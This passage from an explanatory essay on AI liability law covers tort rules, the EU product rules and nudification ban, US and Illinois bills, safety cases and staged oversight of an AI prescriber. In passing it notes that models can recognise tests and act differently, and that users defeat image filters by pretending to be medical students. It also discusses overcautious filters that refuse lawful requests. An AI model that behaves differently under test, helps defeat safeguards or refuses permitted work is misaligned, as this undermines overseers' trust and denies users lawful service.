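He also proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself. He was still proposing strict liability, punitive damages and insurance together in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

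Insurance makes the developer pay for risk before any disaster. It would also bring back much of a process standard, because a sensible insurer would want to see the developer's tests before setting a price. But Ramakrishnan doubts that the risks of such versatile models are easy to insure, and few insurers could pay a $200 billion claim.

The United States handled a similar problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped operators' liability and made them insure up to the cap. Weil opposes copying it for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make any AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

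### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has chosen something close to strict liability for some harms. *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell, 2025) explains that the AI Act has no liability rules for the damage AI systems cause. Victims have to rely on other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

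The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone who suffers an injury, property damage or loss of data can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A false accusation like the one in Munich would not qualify, because the directive doesn't cover damage to reputation.

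A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

The manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on what people could have discovered, so a company can't use it merely because it didn't look. Individual countries can restrict the defence further.

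Firm A would probably have to pay under this directive. The diner was hurt while using the assistant in a foreseeable way. No tester had thought of his question, but somebody could have typed it. The firm might answer that no known method could find one bad phrasing among billions. If courts accepted that argument, the defence would cover a large share of chatbot errors and bring the directive much closer to a negligence rule.

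The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but has since withdrawn it. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but in some cases courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output and ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Sarel thought the proposal might in practice lead to strict liability for high-risk systems and negligence for others, and that this division didn't match the economic reasons for choosing either rule. For example, a system's risk category doesn't show whether its victims could have protected themselves.

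### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were considering a standard closer to negligence. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the law would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

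Limiting a company's duty to "known" risks could make a large difference, because it gives the company a reason not to investigate. A duty to deal with foreseeable risks would also cover those it should have found.

Other proposals focus more on what the system did. Senators from both parties are pushing to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). None of these had become law by early December.

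Liability for unintended actions would suit the cyberattack example, where the victims never agreed to use the model. It would also avoid Ramakrishnan's medicine problem if it applied only when an agent acted by itself, not when a person misused a correct answer. Criminal liability is harder to justify for a careful developer because a conviction normally implies blame, whereas a court can make someone compensate a victim without blaming them (see the discussion of moral luck).

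### Do safe harbours reward care?

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would instead exempt developers from liability for certain very large harms if they had met a few conditions. It covers harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

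To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for and reduces foreseeable critical harms, but the bill sets no minimum quality for the tests or safeguards. A developer doesn't need a new protocol and report if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the new model's risks will differ materially from those of a model it has already evaluated.

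OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The general case for safe harbours is reasonable. A developer that doesn't know what a jury will demand may spend money on the wrong precautions or withhold a useful product, and hindsight bias may lead the jury to call good decisions careless. If the law lists the required steps beforehand, developers know what they must do and have less reason to fear that their own test records will help a victim sue them.

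A safe harbour works like a negligence rule whose standard of care is written in advance. It rewards care if that standard is good and developers wouldn't otherwise meet it. SB 3444 does poorly on both counts, because the developer largely writes its own standard and California already requires large developers to publish and follow a similar framework. Under the bill, complying with another state's substantially similar rules would be enough, so a developer might gain the protection without doing anything new.

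The earlier example shows the problem if we multiply its figures by 20. A release has a 10 percent chance of leading to a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, and a $40 million safeguard would cut the chance to 2 percent. The release earns $50 million before safety costs.

| Rule | Developer's best choice | Developer's expected profit | Victims' expected uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
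| Negligence | Release with the safeguard | $10 million | $20 million |
| Safe harbour, and the protocol includes the safeguard | Release with the safeguard | $10 million | $20 million |
| Safe harbour, and the protocol leaves it out | Release without the safeguard | $50 million | $100 million |

Since the developer writes the protocol, it would earn $40 million more by leaving the safeguard out. A court might call this reckless if the developer knew about the danger and ignored it. But a developer that was merely careless would keep its protection, and so would one that learned of a better safeguard and never updated its protocol. A developer might still do more to protect its reputation or comply with other laws. But the critics are right that, under this kind of safe harbour, liability alone would lead developers to take only the care their protocols require.

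A legislature could set a higher minimum, have independent experts check it, and revise it regularly. Ramakrishnan suggests almost the reverse of a safe harbour, with extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe without using a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. The required level of care would rise as the industry improved, although companies might be wary of adopting new precautions that would create obligations for their rivals.

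SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker instead signed SB 315 on 6 July. It takes effect in January 2027 and makes Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so victims can't sue over a breach of the Act itself. The audits will help victims more if auditors can say that a developer's safety plan is too weak, as well as whether the developer followed it.

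## Can one rule judge both the design and the outputs?

The Illinois bill would have excused a developer for a disaster on the basis of its paperwork. A European ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 combines the design and output standards differently. It targets two kinds of output, and a developer that didn't intend its system to produce them can avoid the ban only if it has safeguards that work.

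### What the EU banned

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act. The ban covers two kinds of output: child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, and realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent.

A provider may not put a system on the EU market if producing this material is the system's intended purpose. A system with some other purpose is also illegal if

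- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design, training, capabilities or features, without significant technical modification, and
- it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

These two routes differ in the same way as the two bomber pilots. A provider that aims at the harm has no excuse, while one that only foresees it has to take serious steps to prevent it.

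The recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and guide its interpretation, explain what counts as a safeguard. Recital 12 mentions removing material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and finished images, detecting abusive accounts, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material, and withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them.

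So a regulator has to look at both the provider's work and its results. A company with a useless filter breaks the law even if it has a long safety policy, but a company with a good filter can miss one image without breaking the law, provided it also deals properly with reported misuse.

The ban would lead to the same results as a process standard. Firm A, which was careful but had an accident, would be safe, while firm B, which was careless but had no accident, would already be breaking the law. But the regulator could catch firm B by typing a few requests, without needing its internal records. The ban itself provides no compensation for the woman in the one image that firm A's filter missed. Recital 16 leaves her whatever remedies her national law provides.

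The ban covers only some of the pictures involved in the scandal that led to it. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts it covers, including exposed buttocks and female breasts, and leaves out partly nude pictures that show none of them. Many of Grok's bikini pictures of adults would therefore be legal under this rule. The ban also leaves out cartoons, nudes of people nobody could identify, and edits that don't increase exposure, such as brightening an existing nude photograph.

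Testing a model for child sexual abuse material may itself be a crime, a problem American companies still face. Recital 13 addresses it in the EU by including tests of a system's compliance among the legitimate uses, but the EU ban's exception applies only in countries whose law provides a defence.

### Users, fines and guidelines

The rule for deployers, the AI Act's word for those who use a system, is narrower. They break it only if they use a system in order to produce the forbidden material. An advertising agency that makes shampoo adverts with a badly protected image model doesn't violate the ban if a nude appears by accident. This is sensible, since only the provider can retrain the model.

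The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If a boy at home uses one to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, his conduct is therefore mainly a matter for criminal law.

The fine for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, compared with €15 million or 3 percent for breaching the high-risk duties. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the limit is the higher of the two figures for most companies but the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. A chatbot company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million, while an undressing site with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000. This lower limit is a problem because Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from small sites. The owner of a site with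 one product would probably worry more about an order to leave the market than about the fine.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. If a system is part of a very large platform, as Grok is part of X, the Commission takes charge. Under recital 32, it starts with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. X's assessments left out Grok, so they would have been a poor starting point, but the AI Office can still investigate the system itself.

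The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began. They explain how the ban works and add to the Commission's existing guidelines on the Act's other prohibitions, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Anyone can comment on the draft until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply for at least five weeks before they see a final version.

The final guidelines may not settle much in court either. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes the existing guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. In practice, companies can use them to see what the Commission is likely to object to.

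### Three invented systems

Suppose a website offers to remove the clothes from people in any photograph. Another company sells a general image model that draws logos and edits holiday pictures, but will also undress a named colleague if someone asks in plain English. A third publishes a downloadable image model whose developers removed nudes from the training data, and it can produce convincing nudes only after someone retrains it on thousands of new pictures.

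| System | Is the forbidden material its purpose? | Is the material foreseeable and reproducible without significant modification? | Are there adequate safeguards? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing site | Yes | Yes | No, only a consent checkbox | Banned |
| General image model | No | Yes | No | Banned until the company adds them |
| Downloadable model | No | No | The test doesn't reach this question | Allowed |

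The website's owner might reply that it is meant only for undressing people in pictures with their agreement, and that every user ticks a box to confirm this. The regulator could look at the owner's adverts, since the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its sales material. Even if the adverts mention only consenting adults, the owner should expect users to upload pictures of other people, and the checkbox doesn't prevent that.

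Under Recital 12, systems for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The site might ask that person for a live video and compare the face with the photograph. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they refused. The recital partly meets that demand for sites like this one.

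The mixed test matters most for the general image model. Its maker never wanted the images, so a ban based on purpose alone would miss it. But after Grok, every maker of image tools should expect users to ask for such images, and this model produces them every time it is asked. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that in such cases the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the forbidden content. The company could therefore keep selling its logo tool while it fixes the photo editor.

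Once the company has added a filter, somebody will try to defeat it. If users can get past it by pretending to be medical students, the company should have expected that, and the filter is inadequate. If an expert needs a week to get past it, the filter was probably adequate, but the company still has to respond once it learns of the method. Koever notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nudes of people and that users can get round those blocks too, so such disputes are unlikely to be rare.

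The downloadable model passes because producing the material would take significant technical modification. Koever explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. If that person then offers it to the public, the ban applies to them.

Small changes to this case make it harder. If the model's only protection were a filter that a user could switch off by deleting one line of code, the deletion would hardly count as significant modification, and the original developer might be held responsible. A stranger might also do the retraining and publish the result as a small add-on file that anyone can install in a minute. The stranger would have done substantial work and the ordinary user almost none, and it is unclear whose effort counts. It would help if the final guidelines settled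 this.

The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Recital 12 allows for this by requiring only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. The developer could stop offering the old version and publish a safer one, but people who want to abuse the model will keep the copy they have.

### Undefined words

The new paragraphs contain no figure for "reproducible", "reliably" or "adequate". Suppose a filter misses one forbidden request in 200. Someone who tries once will almost certainly fail. Someone who lets a program try 200 times succeeds with a probability of

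1 − (199/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The company's lawyer would call that a rare failure, and the victim's lawyer would call it reproducible. If a million people each tried once, the filter would miss about 5,000 images. The American packaging rule avoids this argument by setting a percentage and a test.

In April 2026, while the ban was still a proposal, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) asked legislators to define clearly when image, video and audio tools would fall under it. It wanted the ban to cover only systems that lacked adequate safeguards and whose makers also failed to correct misuse. The final text is similar but looks stricter, because it seems to require providers to both prevent and correct misuse. A company that released an unprotected image editor and fixed it two weeks later would have a decent defence under AlgorithmWatch's version but probably none under the law.

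Supporters of the vaguer wording can point out that a fixed percentage would soon be out of date. If most developers can block 99.99 percent of these requests in two years, a law that accepted 99 percent would protect the weakest of them. A "state of the art" standard rises automatically as developers improve. The wording is also clear in the worst cases, since an image model that complies with every plain request fails under any interpretation.

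This reply is good enough for enforcement against the worst systems, which is where regulators should start anyway. It is less useful to a small developer that has a fairly good filter and wants to know whether to spend another €100,000 on it. The Commission could help by describing a standard test, with a set of requests, a number of attempts at each and an acceptable failure rate, and updating it every year.

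### Will companies block too much?

Under this law, a company can be fined 7 percent of its turnover for allowing forbidden images but not for refusing lawful ones, so it has a reason to be overcautious. Suppose an image service receives a million photo-editing requests a day, and 1,000 of them are for forbidden nudes. The company can choose between two filters, whose error rates are made up for this example.

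| Filter | Forbidden requests it stops | Lawful requests it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate: catches 99 percent and wrongly refuses 1 percent | 990 | 9,990 |
| Strict: catches 99.9 percent and wrongly refuses 5 percent | 999 | 49,950 |

The strict filter stops nine more forbidden images a day and refuses about 40,000 more lawful requests. A legal department might still choose it out of fear. The filter could turn away a swimwear seller, a painter working from a consenting model and a surgeon explaining a breast reconstruction.

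The legislators give their answer in Recital 14, relying on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter lets them restrict a freedom if the restriction is set out in law, leaves the essence of the freedom intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. They accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They weigh this against the rights of the people shown (including dignity, private life and personal data), equality between women and men, and the rights of children.

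It then argues that the ban is closely tailored to its aim. The rule on intimate images covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, only edits that make a picture more explicit, and only cases without consent. A provider that didn't intend the material has to take reasonable and adequate measures, but doesn't have to guarantee that no such image will appear.

This defence is convincing about what the law forbids but less so about how companies will respond, because a cautious company can refuse far more than the law requires. The legislators were also defending their own work, and a court might interpret the law differently.

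But the narrow definition should reduce the problem. A company can check the finished picture for exposed intimate parts instead of refusing every prompt containing the word "bikini", so the swimwear seller's pictures would pass. The people who still lose out would mostly be those who want explicit edits of themselves or of someone who has agreed. Some will have to use a specialist service that checks consent, which is a real burden but a fairly small one compared with what happened on X.

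### Undressing sites still online

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites still worked in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) adds that the tenth site, which operates under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. It also reports that Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without speed cameras.

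A first morning is too early to judge enforcement. These sites are also weak evidence on whether the mixed test is too vague, because most openly offer to undress people and would fail its simplest part. They do show that even a clear rule has to be enforced, particularly against small operators who may be outside the EU.

Some countries aren't ready, either. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Germany is further along. Koever reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency has supervised AI since the summer and has received more than 40 new positions for this work.

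The sites are hard to test. Mantzarlis didn't want to undress a real person without consent, so the test used a photorealistic picture of someone who doesn't exist. None of the ten sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude for free. None of those nudes was illegal, because the ban protects only identifiable people. A site could claim that it would have rejected a photograph of a real person, but checkboxes and pop-up warnings are weak evidence of that.

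Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal safe harbour for testing with real photographs that people have donated. The second option is attractive because it is cheap and doesn't depend on the site's cooperation. An inspector could upload a volunteer's photograph, falsely tick the box and check what the site produces.

Regulators can also pressure the companies these sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites use services from Cloudflare and Google, that at least two send photographs to a model they label as Alibaba's open model Qwen, and that the platform behind one of them advertises on Meta. On the day the ban began, the European Commission asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they prevent the spread of such apps. It asked under the Digital Services Act, which already applied to them.

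Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* that authorities opened investigations into X under existing platform and data protection law almost immediately after the Grok scandal. The best argument for another European rule is that the strongest platform duties apply only to the largest platforms, which don't include an undressing site with half a million visitors.

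Shultz and colleagues want to go further and give app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars their own duties, including liability for "failure to prevent" on the British model. Under Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Such a rule also judges both results and process, but it starts with a harm that has already happened and makes the company prove that it took care. That seems fair for a payment provider that keeps handling an undressing site's subscriptions after several warnings.

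### Safety cases

The EU ban works because the output it is meant to prevent is easy to identify. A regulator can't write a similar ban for every way a general-purpose model might hurt someone. A safety case is a more flexible way to judge both design and outputs. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which the developer must support with test results and evidence about how it built the system.

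Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms in the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong, explain its precautions, and convince a regulator that they are enough. California's law on frontier AI requires a developer to describe what it does about catastrophic risks, and a safety case would also require it to explain why those measures are enough.

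The company behind the meal-planning assistant might start by claiming that when users show signs of an eating disorder, the assistant encourages them to eat less in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. By the rule of three, 300,000 realistic test conversations without a failure would be just enough to support the claim.

A reviewer would ask how the company knows there were no failures. If another AI model graded the conversations and missed half of the harmful replies, the tests would show only that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, and the argument would fail. The reviewer would also ask who wrote the test conversations, whether they resemble what users type, and whether the company changed the model after the tests. These questions are about process, but the answers determine how far the test results can be trusted.

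*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer might argue that the system can't cause a disaster, that the controls around it would stop one, or that it wouldn't cause one even though it could. The third argument is the hardest to support with tests alone, because some models can recognise a test. The developer would need other evidence, such as how it trained the model and how the model behaves in real use.

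The developer has to persuade someone who is free to refuse before release, and then keep its argument true afterward, because a one-off approval would miss problems that appear later. If the meal planner starts ordering groceries, or complaints reveal a kind of user that the tests left out, part of the argument no longer holds, and the developer has to repair the argument or restrict the product.

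A safety case can still become a formality. In 2006 a fire on a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on board. A 2009 official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

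AI companies would face the same temptation, and a launch date would add pressure. A written argument makes it easier for an outsider to find the weak step, but only if the outsider is competent and has time to look. Paying a second team to argue that the system is dangerous, and giving the regulator both documents, would help.

### Prescriptions for acne

A regulator can also let a system start operating under close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Suppose a state lets a company's AI system prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit.

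The state has to approve the system before it prescribes anything, and the system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. This limits the harm from a bad decision before anyone has measured how often the system makes one. A physician then approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after the system makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

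In the first stage, a physician can stop a mistake before the patient gets the prescription. In the next stage, the patient may already be using the cream, but a physician still reviews the case and can warn them. Under weekly sampling, most prescriptions get no individual check, and the reviews mainly show how often the system makes mistakes.

The early stages provide only limited evidence. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the rule of three would show only that the rate of such mistakes was probably below 3 percent. After 500 clean cases, it would probably be below 0.6 percent. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, such as prescribing a cream that is unsuitable in pregnancy, has about a 61 percent chance of not occurring among the first 500. These figures also assume that the physicians notice every mistake, but someone who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions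 in a row may read the next one less carefully.

For acne creams, this is probably acceptable. The worst outcomes are mostly mild, patients can stop using the cream, and sampling will eventually find the less common mistakes. The same numbers would be far too small for a system that prescribed opioids or chemotherapy. They would also be of little use for a general chatbot, which might serve 500 people in its first second and have users who try to make it fail.

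The results should matter more than the number of patients. If physicians had to correct 15 of the first 100 prescriptions, it would be reckless to relax the checks at the 101st patient. If the company replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, a physician should go back to approving every prescription, because the earlier reviews would mostly be evidence about a system the company no longer used.
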